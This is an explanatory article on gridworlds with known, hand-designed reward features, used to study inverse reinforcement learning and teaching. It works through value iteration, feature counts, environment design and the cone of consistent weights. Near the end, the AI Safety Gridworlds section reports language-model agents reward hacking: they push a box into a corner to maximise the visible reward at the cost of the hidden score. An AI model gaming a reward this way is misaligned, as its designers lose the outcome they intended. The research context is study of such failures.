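# Gridworlds with hand-designed reward features for studying reward learning and teaching

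## What is a gridworld with a known reward, and why study reward learning in one?

A gridworld is a small simulated environment made up of a rectangle of cells. An agent, here a program that chooses actions, moves through the cells one step at a time. Each cell has a reward, a number that measures how good it is for the agent to be there, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the program receives the reward and has to find good behaviour. Reward learning is the reverse problem. A program called the learner is given behaviour, or other evidence of what someone wants, and has to find the reward. Researchers often study this problem in a gridworld whose reward they wrote themselves, so they can check the learner's answer against it.

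Reward learning is of practical interest for tasks whose reward is hard to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. As Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a designer can reward a car for matching the speed of the traffic it is joining, but then has to tune further terms for merging at a safe distance. It may be easier to learn the reward by watching people merge than to guess those terms.

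### A grid of six cells

In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) use a grid small enough to work through by hand:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | terminal | grey | white |
| **Bottom** | white | white | white |

The agent can move up, down, left or right. Every move succeeds unless it would take the agent into the outer wall, in which case the agent stays where it is. The run ends when the agent reaches the terminal cell. The agent has two sensible routes from the top right. It can go straight across the grey cell, or go down and around through the three white cells of the bottom row.

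The formal model of such an environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (here the six cells), a set of actions (the four moves), transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s) for each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Moves in the six-cell grid are deterministic, so every transition probability is 0 or 1.

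The reward need not be a separate number for every cell. The experimenter can describe each cell by a few features, which are numbers φ computed from it, and attach a weight w to each feature. The reward is then the weighted sum

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w_white φ_white(s) + w_grey φ_grey(s).

A white cell has features (1, 0), the grey cell has (0, 1), and the terminal cell has (0, 0), so its reward is 0. Suppose the experimenter sets the ground-truth weights to w_white = −1 and w_grey = −4. Each step on white then gives a reward of −1, and each step on grey gives −4. The negative weights give the agent a reason to reach the terminal cell. If white cells gave +1, the best plan would be to stay on them forever.

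Discounting makes later rewards count for less. The agent multiplies the reward it collects at step t by γ^t, with the starting cell as step 0. With γ = 0.9, if the first four cells are white, their rewards add up to −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 = −3.439, rather than −4 without discounting.

### What the best behaviour is

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the theory, begins with a broader definition that lets the rule use everything that has happened so far. With a fixed reward and discount factor, remembering the past doesn't help the agent, because some optimal policy depends only on the current state and gives a single action in each state.

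The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there onwards. Under an optimal policy the values satisfy Bellman's equation:

V(s) = R(s) + γ max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

In words, a cell's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of the best cell the agent can move to next. Value iteration solves the equation by starting with a value of zero for every cell, putting those values into the right-hand side, and repeating with the results. Rawat and Rust explain that this works from any starting guess because each sweep over the cells multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most γ, so all guesses converge to the same solution. On the six-cell grid, four sweeps give the exact values.

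| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | −4 | −3.439 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | −1.9 | −2.71 |

The optimal policy follows from the table. At the top right, the agent can move to the grey cell (−4) or the cell below (−2.71). It goes down because −2.71 is higher, then left twice, then up into the terminal cell.

There is a second way to reach the same values, and most of the theory of reward learning rests on it. Instead of adding up rewards along a route, add up features. The discounted feature counts μ of a policy are the expected totals of each feature, with later steps counted less. Because the weights do not change from step to step, they come out of the sum:

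V = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t)] = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ.

The environment and the policy fix μ, and what the agent wants enters only through w. The route across the grey cell has counts of 1 for white and 0.9 for grey, so its value is −1 − 3.6 = −4.6. The route round has counts of 3.439 and 0, and its value is −3.439. For other weights nobody has to walk the routes again. Going round is at least as good whenever 3.439 w_white ≥ w_white + 0.9 w_grey, which simplifies to w_grey ≤ 2.71 w_white. With white at −1, the detour pays once grey costs more than 2.71. (Brown and Niekum count the terminal cell as white, which changes their figure to 2.539.)

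### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from behaviour. The learner usually knows the grid, the moves, the discount factor and the features, but not the reward weights. It infers the weights from one or more demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions from a demonstrator who acts on the true weights. A demonstrator who chooses what to show with the learner's inference in mind is called a teacher.

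A learner could also copy the demonstrator without learning the reward, a method that Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, calls simple but fragile. Copying teaches the agent to go down from the top right. If the bottom row is then walled off, the copied move no longer works, but an agent that has learned the two weights can work out that it should now cross the grey cell. More generally, Arora and Doshi point out that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable while the reward still applies.

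Perfectly optimal demonstrators are a convenient fiction. An optimal policy normally takes the same action every time it reaches a state, and people do not. Many papers therefore assume a noisily rational demonstrator, who picks better actions more often:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the behaviour approaches the optimum. At the top right of the six-cell grid the four values are −3.439 for down, −4.6 for left into the grey cell, and about −4.095 for each of the two moves into the wall. With β = 1 the demonstrator goes down 43% of the time, crosses the grey cell 13% of the time and bumps into one wall or the other 44% of the time. With β = 5 the share for down rises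 to 93%. (In Arora and Doshi the constant divides the value instead of multiplying it, so a large constant means more noise.)

Rawat and Rust show that the models economists use to infer preferences from sequences of choices give the same probabilities as this formula. In those models, the person always chooses optimally, but the choices look random because they depend on circumstances the observer cannot see. This difference in interpretation matters when asking whether the demonstrator makes mistakes, but it has little effect on fitting weights to a given set of choices.

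### The first experiment

Stuart Russell introduced the idea of IRL in 1998. He and Andrew Ng posed the problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They saw it as a way to teach a machine a skill by demonstration and to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is maximising.

Their first test used a 5 by 5 grid, which Shaz-5 describes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public reimplementation. The agent starts at the lower left and heads for the upper right corner, which holds the only reward and ends the run. It moves in the four compass directions, but each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction instead. The learner received the complete optimal policy (one action per cell) and the transition probabilities, and had to recover the reward for each of the 25 cells. This gave every cell its own feature, so the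 test did not yet use a few shared features like the white and grey ones above.

Ng and Russell had proved exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal, but far too many rewards qualify. A reward of zero everywhere always does, since every policy is then as good as any other. So they added two preferences and used a linear program (a standard method for optimising under linear constraints) to choose among the rewards. The first preference favoured rewards that make the demonstrated action better than the next-best action by as much as possible, with a cap on the size of any reward. The second penalised the total size of the rewards, with strength λ, which pushes the rewards in most cells towards zero.

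The recovered reward depended on λ. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer that reprints some of the original figures, shows the estimated reward becoming simpler as the penalty rises. Shaz-5 reports a recovered reward close to the true one. This result is encouraging, but the penalty is based on a guess that few cells carry reward, which was correct in this grid because the experimenters had rewarded a single corner.

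More recently, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) measured how closely the method's recovered reward matches the true one in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*. They used a 16 by 16 grid with a fifth action, staying put, and a 10% chance of a random move. They gave the program the full optimal policy and set λ to 2. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means identical up to a positive scale factor and a random guess scores about 0. The best action under the recovered reward matched the true best action in 94% of cells, and the computation took 1.65 seconds. Since the method allows only rewards under which the demonstrated policy is optimal, the remaining 6% are presumably cells where the recovered reward leaves two or more actions tied. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the program returns zero everywhere once λ passes a certain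 value, so λ has to stay below it.

### Why the experimenter should know the answer

Both the 0.85 and the 94% require a true reward to compare with. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24%. But no list of the travellers' real weights exists, so nobody can say which of the 360 million parameters are right.

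*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from people's preferences between pieces of behaviour, faces the same problem because a human judge's true reward is unavailable. It instead uses a simulated judge whose preferences follow from a chosen reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) also uses the true reward to generate data in its experiments with synthetic preferences, and hides that reward from the learning algorithm.

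Knowing the true reward also lets an experimenter measure how much reward a learner's mistake loses. Suppose a learner watches someone in the six-cell grid and concludes that the penalty for grey is 2 rather than 4. It will cross the grey cell and earn −4.6 under the true weights, whereas the detour would have earned −3.439. The difference, 1.161, is its regret from that starting cell, which is the true reward lost by acting on the learned weights. A learner that infers a penalty of 3 is also wrong about the weight, but it takes the detour and loses no reward. Arora and Doshi recommend an error measure of this kind, based on lost value, and note that it works only where the true reward is available.

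The small size of the grid matters as much as the known reward. An IRL algorithm typically has to solve the decision process again for each candidate reward. One sweep of value iteration takes on the order of |A||S|² operations for |A| actions and |S| states. That is 144 operations for the six-cell grid and 640,000 for a 20 by 20 grid with four actions, which is still trivial for a computer. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the environment, so researchers have to approximate the solution in large problems. If a learner then fails, the error may come from its inference about the reward or from its planning. Planning in a small grid is exact, so the error must come from the inference or the assumptions behind it.

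The drawback of this arrangement is that it relies on those assumptions. A simulated demonstrator behaves as its programmer decided, and a learner built on the same formula has an easier task than it would with a person. *B-Pref* acknowledges that real people are not perfectly rational, and gives its simulated judge a range of irrationalities to test how well algorithms handle them.

Researchers still test new methods on small grids. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) tests learning from poor demonstrations on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 teleporting portals, and scores each learned reward by how far the true expert's behaviour falls short of optimal under that reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a smaller grid, where the learner knows the reward of every cell but one and sees a single demonstration from a noisily rational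 expert with β = 1. After the demonstration, the learner's best plan goes through the unknown cell, with an estimated value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for avoiding it. The method is a fast approximation, and the grid is small enough that the paper could also check it against a slow sampling method that draws from the correct probability distribution over rewards. The two agreed well.

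## How is such an environment built?

Each choice an experimenter makes when building a gridworld affects what a demonstration can reveal about the reward. The grid below has 64 cells, enough to give the agent three quite different routes.

```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  M  M  M  .  .
.  .  .  M  M  M  .  .
.  .  .  M  M  M  .  .
.  .  .  M  M  M  .  .
S  .  .  M  M  M  .  G
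c  c  c  c  c  c  c  c
```

The agent starts at S, and the run ends when it reaches the goal G. M marks mud, c marks cells next to the cliff just beyond the bottom edge, and a dot marks plain ground. The agent moves up, down, left or right and never slips. A move into the outer edge leaves it where it is, so it cannot fall off the cliff. The discount factor is γ = 0.95, and there is no limit on the number of steps.

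Three features describe each cell: whether it is not the goal, whether it is mud, and whether it is next to the cliff. The ground-truth weights are −1, −3 and −2. A plain cell has features (1, 0, 0) and gives a reward of −1. Mud has (1, 1, 0) and gives −4, a cell by the cliff has (1, 0, 1) and gives −3, and the goal has (0, 0, 0) and gives 0.

A learner that knows these features has to find three numbers. If the experimenter had written a table with a separate reward for each cell, the learner would have to find 64. Features also let the learner apply whatever it infers about one mud cell to the other 14, which it would have to learn about separately with a table.

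### The steps in order

The designer chooses the layout first because it determines which routes exist. From S, the agent needs 7 moves to go straight through the mud, 9 to go along the cliff and 17 to go around the top of the mud.

Terminal cells are easy to get wrong. Suppose the agent could fall off the cliff, and a fall ended the run with a reward of 0. Because every step has a negative reward, the agent would walk off the edge for a total of −3.85 rather than take the best route to the goal, which totals −11.64. Positive rewards cause the opposite problem. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses random grids in which each cell has a 10% chance of being terminal, and the 10% of cells with the highest rewards are terminal too. The paper notes that the best policy sometimes avoids these high-reward terminal cells and stays forever on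 another cell with a positive reward.

The designer next chooses the actions and the slip probability. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011), the agent can step in four directions or stay put, and each action has a 30% chance of moving it in a different random direction. The intended move therefore happens 70% of the time, compared with 77.5% if a slip could pick any of the four directions, including the intended one. Slips make the agent keep further from penalized cells, and they also take it to places it would never choose, so demonstrations cover more of the grid. They can also mislead a learner that underestimates the slip probability. If a slip could send the agent over the cliff to a heavy penalty, the agent would avoid the edge even if the weight for being next to it were zero, and the learner would attribute the avoidance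 to that weight.

The discount factor can change the best route while the weights stay the same:

| Route | Moves | Total without discounting | Total with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the mud | 7 | −16 | −13.37 |
| Along the cliff | 9 | −19 | −15.15 |
| Over the top | 17 | −17 | −11.64 |

Without discounting, the agent goes through the mud. With γ = 0.95 it takes the detour, because the extra steps come late. A learner that sees the detour but assumes no discounting will conclude that the straight route was worse, and therefore that the mud penalty is at least 3.33 on top of the ordinary step penalty, which rules out the true value of 3.

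A step limit (the horizon) has a similar effect. If the run stopped after 16 steps, the agent could not finish the detour, and its best plan would be to bump into the wall at S until time ran out. Under a limit, the best action in a cell can also depend on how many steps remain.

The feature map then turns the layout into numbers and determines which rewards the experimenter can write. The comparison below covers the main kinds of feature.

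For a single illustration, the experimenter can choose the weights by hand, as here. A study usually draws many sets of weights from a probability distribution, so that the result does not depend on one favorable set. In the 8 by 8 grid, each weight could come from a uniform distribution between −5 and 0. This range excludes positive weights because they could again keep the agent away from the goal. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly force the collision weight in a driving simulator to be zero or negative, because a positive weight would describe a driver who seeks crashes. In grids with a separate reward for each cell, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* draws the rewards from a normal distribution with mean −1, which is equivalent to a mean of 0 with a time penalty of 1 per step. The learner often uses the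 distribution that the experimenter drew from as its prior, its belief before it sees any demonstration. This is another advantage it would not have with a real person.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the best routes unchanged, so researchers often fix the scale by normalising each set of weights to length 1. In the example, dividing the weights by √14, or about 3.74, gives −0.27, −0.80 and −0.53. This makes a noisily rational demonstrator behave as if β had fallen by a factor of 3.74, so the experimenter has to choose β and the scale together.

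The features may need scaling too. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method from 2015, scales every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and then multiplies it by 1 − γ. This keeps all discounted feature counts at or below 1. The step count of the detour, for example, falls from 11.64 to 0.58. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues scale the features because the method takes exponentials of total rewards, which can become too large for a computer to handle.

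The experimenter can now solve the grid exactly by value iteration. Starting from zero, 18 sweeps give the correct value for every cell, including −11.64 at S. The simulated demonstrator acts on these values. Even a perfect demonstrator must break ties, because 126 routes over the top are equally good. If the code always breaks ties by taking the first action listed, every demonstration will follow the same path and miss most of the plain ground. A noisily rational demonstrator with β = 5 takes more varied routes. At S it goes up 47% of the time, goes right 47% of the time and bumps into the left wall 6% of the time. It almost never steps down towards the cliff.

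The last step is to make held-out layouts, which keep the same features and weights but change the map, to expose errors that don't affect behavior in the original grid. Suppose a learner gets the first two weights right but puts the cliff weight at −1.2 instead of −2. In the original grid it still takes the detour and has zero regret. If the experimenter extends the mud to the top edge, the detour disappears, and the learner takes the cliff edge when it should cross the mud, for a regret of 1.78.

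For this reason, Levine and colleagues test each learned reward on four extra random layouts. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still tests on new layouts, moving the objects while keeping their number and the grid size. An experimenter can also change how the agent moves. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a reward in an open grid and tests it in a "blocked" and a "sticky" version. These tests are useful only if the change sends the agent somewhere new. Tran and colleagues found that ordinary routes in a four-room grid already passed the features that mattered, so plausible changes to the environment tested little. They ran their transfer test in a simulated recommender system instead.

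In short pseudocode, the whole procedure is:

```
draw a layout and mark the goal as terminal
P  <- transition probabilities, including slips
F  <- table of features, one row per cell          (64 x 3)
w  <- draw from the prior, then rescale            (here -1, -3, -2)
R  <- F w
V  <- 0 for every cell
repeat until V stops changing:
    for each non-goal cell s:
        V(s) <- R(s) + γ max_a Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s')
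Q(s,a) <- R(s) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s')
demos  <- walks from S, choosing a with probability ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))
w_hat  <- learner(P, F, γ, demos)                  (w stays hidden)
for the original layout and each held-out layout:
    regret <- true value of the best policy for w
              - true value of the best policy for w_hat
```

### Families of features

The choice of features involves a trade-off. More features can describe more rewards, but they leave the learner with more to find out.

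| Features | Rewards they can express | Rewards they cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator per cell | Any reward that depends only on the cell | A rule that carries over to a new layout |
| Regions | A separate value for each part of the map | Differences between cells in one region |
| Tile colours | A price for each kind of ground, wherever it lies | Two tiles of one colour with different values |
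| Radial basis functions | Smooth hills and valleys | Sharp boundaries |
| Distances to objects | Attraction to or avoidance of a kind of object | Liking one object only when another is near |
| Objects collected | The value of each kind of object | The cost of the ground crossed on the way |

Giving each region its own feature leaves fewer reward values to learn than a full table, but more than a handful of colours. In a variation on a grid by Abbeel and Ng, Audiffren and colleagues divide a 16 by 16 grid into 64 blocks of four cells and give each block its own feature. This cuts the number of unknowns from 256 to 64. But the learner would have to assign the same reward to all four cells in a block even if only one of them were mud.

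Their second grid shows that region features can also be too expressive. It has 36 cells and three features, one for a pit in the middle and one for each of the two edges that lead around it. The expert only wants to avoid the pit, but its single demonstration follows one edge, so a learner could reasonably conclude that the expert prefers that edge. The learner could not make this mistake if both edges shared one feature.

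Tile colours, like the white and grey cells of the six-cell grid, are the simplest features that carry over to a new map. Experiments with human teachers use them too, because people can quickly tell the tiles apart. The mud in the 8 by 8 grid is the same kind of feature. "Next to a cliff" is slightly different because it depends on a cell's surroundings rather than the ground itself.

A radial basis function is a bump that is highest at a chosen centre and fades with distance:

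φ_i(s) = exp(−‖x_s − c_i‖² / (2σ²)).

Here x_s is the position of the cell, c_i is the centre of bump i, and σ sets its width. With σ = 1, the feature is 1 at the centre, 0.61 one cell away and 0.14 two cells away in a straight line. A few bumps can describe a reward over a grid of any size. However, a weight that changes the reward of one cell also changes the reward of its neighbours, so bumps suit a pleasant area better than a single patch of mud.

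Levine and colleagues introduced Objectworld, an environment whose features are based on distances to objects. The objects lie at random on an N by N grid, and each has an inner and an outer colour out of C possible colours. In one version, the features are the 2C distances from a cell to the nearest object with each inner or outer colour. In a weighted sum of these distances, every extra unit of distance changes the reward by the same amount, so the reward cannot depend on red objects within three cells and ignore those further away. The other version makes this possible with yes-or-no features, such as "a red object is less than 3 cells away", but a 32 by 32 grid with two colours then needs 128 features instead of 4. In both versions, a weighted sum of the features cannot reward being near one colour only where another is nearby. Levine and colleagues deliberately chose this kind of reward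 to defeat methods that assume a weighted sum.

A feature can also describe an event instead of a place. Tran and colleagues scatter 48 objects in four colours over a 19 by 19 grid, and the agent collects an object by entering its cell. The four features record the colour of any object collected in that step. This is a natural way to describe an agent whose goal is to acquire things, but it makes the decision process much larger, because the state must include the objects' locations. Collected objects reappear in random empty cells, but even if they vanished, there would be 2⁴⁸ combinations of objects still on the grid, or about 280 trillion. Exact value iteration is therefore impractical. Tran and colleagues instead train the expert by reinforcement learning, so its behaviour may not be optimal, and this may account for part of the learner's error.

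### Designs that fail

Even with suitable features, a layout can prevent a weight from having the effect the experimenter intended. This happened in an experiment by Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), reported in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*. They tested whether their method could sort mixed demonstrations from several simulated experts by the reward behind each one. The experts acted in a 10 by 10 Objectworld with 16 yes-or-no features for the colours of nearby objects. A "red-lover" had a positive weight on red and a negative weight on blue, and a "blue-lover" had the reverse.

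The random layout contained no blue objects, so the blue-loving expert could only act on its preference by avoiding red. The main result didn't reveal this problem, because seeking red and avoiding red still look very different. The method sorted the two experts' demonstrations perfectly, with a score of 1.000 on a scale where 0 is chance.

The problem showed up when Katupilla and Lakshminath added a "black-lover". The score fell to 0.58 because an expert that only avoids red can go almost anywhere, and its routes overlapped with the black-lover's. Of the 20 other random layouts they then tried, only one contained red, blue and black objects, and the score on it was 0.48. Blue was so common on that layout, at 54% of cells, that the blue-lover and the black-lover often took similar routes, and the method kept merging them. Besides checking that every colour is present, the experimenter should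 solve the grid for each intended reward and check that the resulting behaviour differs.

Small changes to the 8 by 8 grid produce other failures. If mud covered the whole bottom row and no other cells, the mud and cliff features would be equal in every cell, and only the sum of their weights, −5, would affect behaviour. Weights of −3 and −2 would produce the same demonstrations as −1 and −4, so a learner could not tell them apart until it saw a layout with mud elsewhere.

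A feature can also be too rare to affect the agent's behavior. If the only mud were a single cell in the top left corner, the agent would walk straight from S to G whatever the penalty for mud, because it has no reason to visit that corner. A rare positive reward can also have no effect if it is too small or too far away to justify the detour.

A layout with only one sensible route is just as uninformative. If walls closed the top two rows and the bottom row, the agent would have to cross the mud to reach the goal. With the step weight at −1, its demonstration would show only that the mud penalty is below 5.71, above which standing still forever would be better. In the original grid, the agent could also reach the goal by other routes. It would cross the mud if the mud penalty were below 2.29, and it would take the cliff edge if the cliff-edge penalty were below 1.09. When the agent takes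 the detour instead, the learner can infer that neither penalty is below its threshold.

### Software

A researcher can write a small grid from scratch in an afternoon, but several libraries provide some of the parts. MiniGrid, which the Farama Foundation maintains, is a popular Python collection of grids with walls, doors, keys and lava. Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Minigrid & Miniworld* that the user defines the layout in one short function and can replace the reward by overriding another. Moves are deterministic by default, and an add-on makes them random.

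MiniGrid's defaults are better suited to reinforcement learning than to the recipe above. The agent turns left or right and walks forward, so its state includes the direction it faces, and a grid with 64 open cells has 256 states. By default, the agent may see only part of the grid. The program also runs one step at a time, so exact value iteration requires building the table of transition probabilities separately.

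The default reward is a bigger obstacle. The agent receives nothing until it completes the task, and the more steps it takes, the smaller the reward. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that finishes on step 20 receives 0.82. The same move into the same goal can therefore earn different amounts, which breaks the assumption that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Pignatelli, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *NAVIX*, warn that this may cast doubt on older MiniGrid results. NAVIX instead gives 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else.

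NAVIX rewrites MiniGrid in JAX, a Python library for fast computation on graphics processors, mainly to make it faster. In a basic test with eight copies of each environment running simultaneously, it was on average more than 45 times faster than the original. Pignatelli and colleagues also trained 2,048 agents in parallel on a single processor. The extra speed makes little difference for a grid that value iteration solves immediately, but it helps when the expert has to be trained. Tran and colleagues built their object-collecting grid in NAVIX.

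The "imitation" library comes closest to the full procedure. Its tutorial, *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses Cliffworld, a grid 7 cells wide and 4 high with a limit of 40 steps. The software supplies the transition probabilities and true rewards as tables, computes the expert's policy exactly, and plots the learned reward beside the true one.

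The tutorial also shows how much the features matter. The learner's only features are each cell's x and y coordinates. A weighted sum of these is a tilted plane, which cannot match the true reward, and the resulting agent earned 116 on average, compared with the expert's 325. With a small neural network using the same coordinates, the agent earned 325, but the learned reward still looked quite different from the true one. Only the top row gives a reward, but the network assigned almost as much to the cells below it, because an upward wind pushes the agent with probability 0.3 at every step and soon carries it to the top.

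### AI Safety Gridworlds

The well-known *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses a hidden reward to test for unsafe behaviour, not to study reward learning or teaching. It has eight kinds of test, on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. In several of them, the agent gets +50 for reaching a goal and −1 per step, with no discounting and a limit of 100 steps. The agent sees this reward and learns from it, but the experimenters score the agent with a separate performance function that it never sees. In half of the tests, the two functions differ because the visible reward leaves out something the designers care about.

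In one test, a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent cannot retrieve it, and a longer route leaves it movable. The visible reward does not depend on the box, but the performance function subtracts 10 if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a wall. These penalties could be written as two more features with weights of −10 and −5. However, Leike and colleagues set the numbers by hand for this one grid. They did not draw weights from a distribution, provide demonstrations or ask a learner to recover the numbers. They left reward learning out of the collection because they found it harder to express as a gridworld.

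The agent therefore has no evidence about the hidden part of the score. Leike and colleagues accept that the test may seem unfair, but they wanted to show what happens when a designer's reward is incomplete. Researchers now run the same grids with language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), agents in the box-pushing test averaged 32.3 on the visible reward and 22.8 on the hidden one. If the original penalties applied, the gap of 9.5 means they pushed the box into a corner in at least nine runs out of ten. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) comes closer to reward learning, because its agents read a description of the grid that omits the hidden score and must work out from experience which actions are dangerous.

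## Why do a few known features make a reward recoverable?

When a demonstrator takes one action rather than another, the choice implies that the chosen action's feature counts are worth at least as much as the other's, which gives an inequality in the weights. With two or three weights, a few such inequalities can rule out most of the possible values, and a larger grid does not add weights.

### From a choice to an inequality

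Suppose the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and a is optimal. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted feature counts from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards:

μ(s, a) = φ(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s′).

Here μ(s′) stands for the counts from the next cell onwards. Because the value of any behaviour is the weights times its counts, Q(s, a) = w·μ(s, a). An optimal action is at least as good as every other action b, so

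Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b)

w·μ(s, a) ≥ w·μ(s, b)

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

The difference in brackets is a list of k numbers, one for each feature. The weights that make the left side zero form a plane through the origin (a line if there are two weights), and the inequality excludes all weights on one side of it. The plane goes through the origin because doubling all the weights doubles both values and leaves the choice unchanged.

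Each further choice adds another linear constraint on the reward weights. The weights that satisfy all the constraints form the consistent set, meaning all the weights under which the observed behaviour is optimal. This set is a cone with its point at the origin. It has at most k dimensions, where k is the number of features, however many cells the grid has.

### The cone in the six-cell grid

At the top right of the six-cell grid, the demonstrator goes down and around the grey cell instead of left across it. The detour has discounted counts of 3.439 for white and 0 for grey, and the short route has 1 and 0.9. The choice therefore implies 2.439 w_white − 0.9 w_grey ≥ 0, or w_grey ≤ 2.71 w_white. The factor 2.71 is 1 + γ + γ², with γ = 0.9, because both routes begin on the same white cell and the detour then has three white cells where the short route has one grey cell.

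The demonstrator could also have bumped into a wall and gone around one step later. The counts for that are (1 + 0.9 × 3.439, 0) = (4.095, 0). Since the demonstrator did not wait,

(3.439 − 4.095) w_white ≥ 0

w_white ≤ 0.

On a graph with w_white on the horizontal axis and w_grey on the vertical axis, the weights that satisfy these two inequalities form a wedge with its tip at the origin. One edge runs straight down the vertical axis, and the other passes through (−1, −2.71). The angle between them is arctan(1/2.71), or about 20 degrees out of 360. The ground-truth weights (−1, −4) lie inside the wedge, 14 degrees from the vertical edge.

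A demonstration that starts from the bottom middle cell leaves more possibilities open. The demonstrator goes left and then up, with counts of (1.9, 0). Going up across the grey cell would have given (1, 0.9), and bumping into the bottom wall first would have given (2.71, 0). The inequalities are

0.9 w_white − 0.9 w_grey ≥ 0, so w_grey ≤ w_white

(1.9 − 2.71) w_white ≥ 0, so w_white ≤ 0.

The wedge now spans 45 degrees, from the vertical edge to the diagonal through (−1, −1). Brown and Niekum point out that white and grey could still have equal weights, given this demonstration. A learner that settled on equal weights would cross the grey cell when starting from the top right, for a regret of 1.161. A teacher who could choose the starting cell would do better to start the demonstration at the top right.

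The complete optimal policy gives 15 inequalities, because each of the five non-terminal cells has three alternatives to the best move. Most of them repeat each other:

| Cell | Best move | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | Down | w_grey ≤ 2.71 w_white and w_white ≤ 0 |
| Grey | Left | w_grey ≤ 0 and w_white ≤ 0 |
| Bottom right | Left | w_white ≤ 0 |
| Bottom middle | Left | w_grey ≤ w_white and w_white ≤ 0 |
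| Bottom left | Up | w_white ≤ 0 |

The two inequalities from the top-right cell imply all the others, so one demonstration from there is as informative about the weights as the whole policy.

### Ng and Russell's theorem

An optimal policy has to satisfy these inequalities. The converse is also true: if no change to a single action would improve a policy in any cell, the policy is optimal. Ng and Russell used this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* to describe every reward for which a given policy is optimal. In the matrix form that Brown and Niekum restate, the condition is

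(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R is the column of rewards, one for each cell, and I is the identity matrix. P_π holds the transition probabilities when the agent follows the policy, and P_a holds them when it always takes action a. The inverse matrix equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so each row lists how often the agent will visit each cell from a given start, with later visits counted less. Multiplying it by R gives the value of each cell. The condition requires that, from every cell, the next cell under the policy is worth at least as much, on average, as the next cell under action a.

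In this form, the unknowns are the rewards of all the cells, so in Ng and Russell's 5 by 5 grid the cone has 25 dimensions. With features, R = Φw, where Φ has one row of features per cell and w contains the k feature weights. The same inequalities then apply to only k unknowns.

The six-cell grid shows how much this helps. If every cell had its own reward, the choice to go down at the top right would imply only that

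r_grey ≤ r_bottom right + 0.9 r_bottom middle + 0.81 r_bottom left.

The grey cell might be bad, or any of the three bottom cells might be good. Once the learner knows that the three bottom cells are all white, it knows they have the same reward, and the inequality becomes a limit on the ratio of two weights.

The 8 by 8 grid with mud and a cliff has 63 non-goal cells, which give 189 inequalities in only three unknown weights. The agent's detour from S implies w_mud ≤ 2.29 w_step and w_cliff ≤ 1.09 w_step, where w_step is the weight for not being at the goal. The agent does not linger at S, so w_step ≤ 0. These three inequalities alone exclude about 97% of the directions in which the weight vector could point.

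For many purposes, it does not matter where in the cone the learner's answer lies. Brown and Niekum conclude that weights in the cone of the full policy give zero regret, provided the reward is not the same in every cell. This is safe inside the cone, but on its edges other policies can also be optimal. With w_white = 0 and w_grey = −1, for example, the demonstrated policy is optimal, but so is wandering over the white cells forever.

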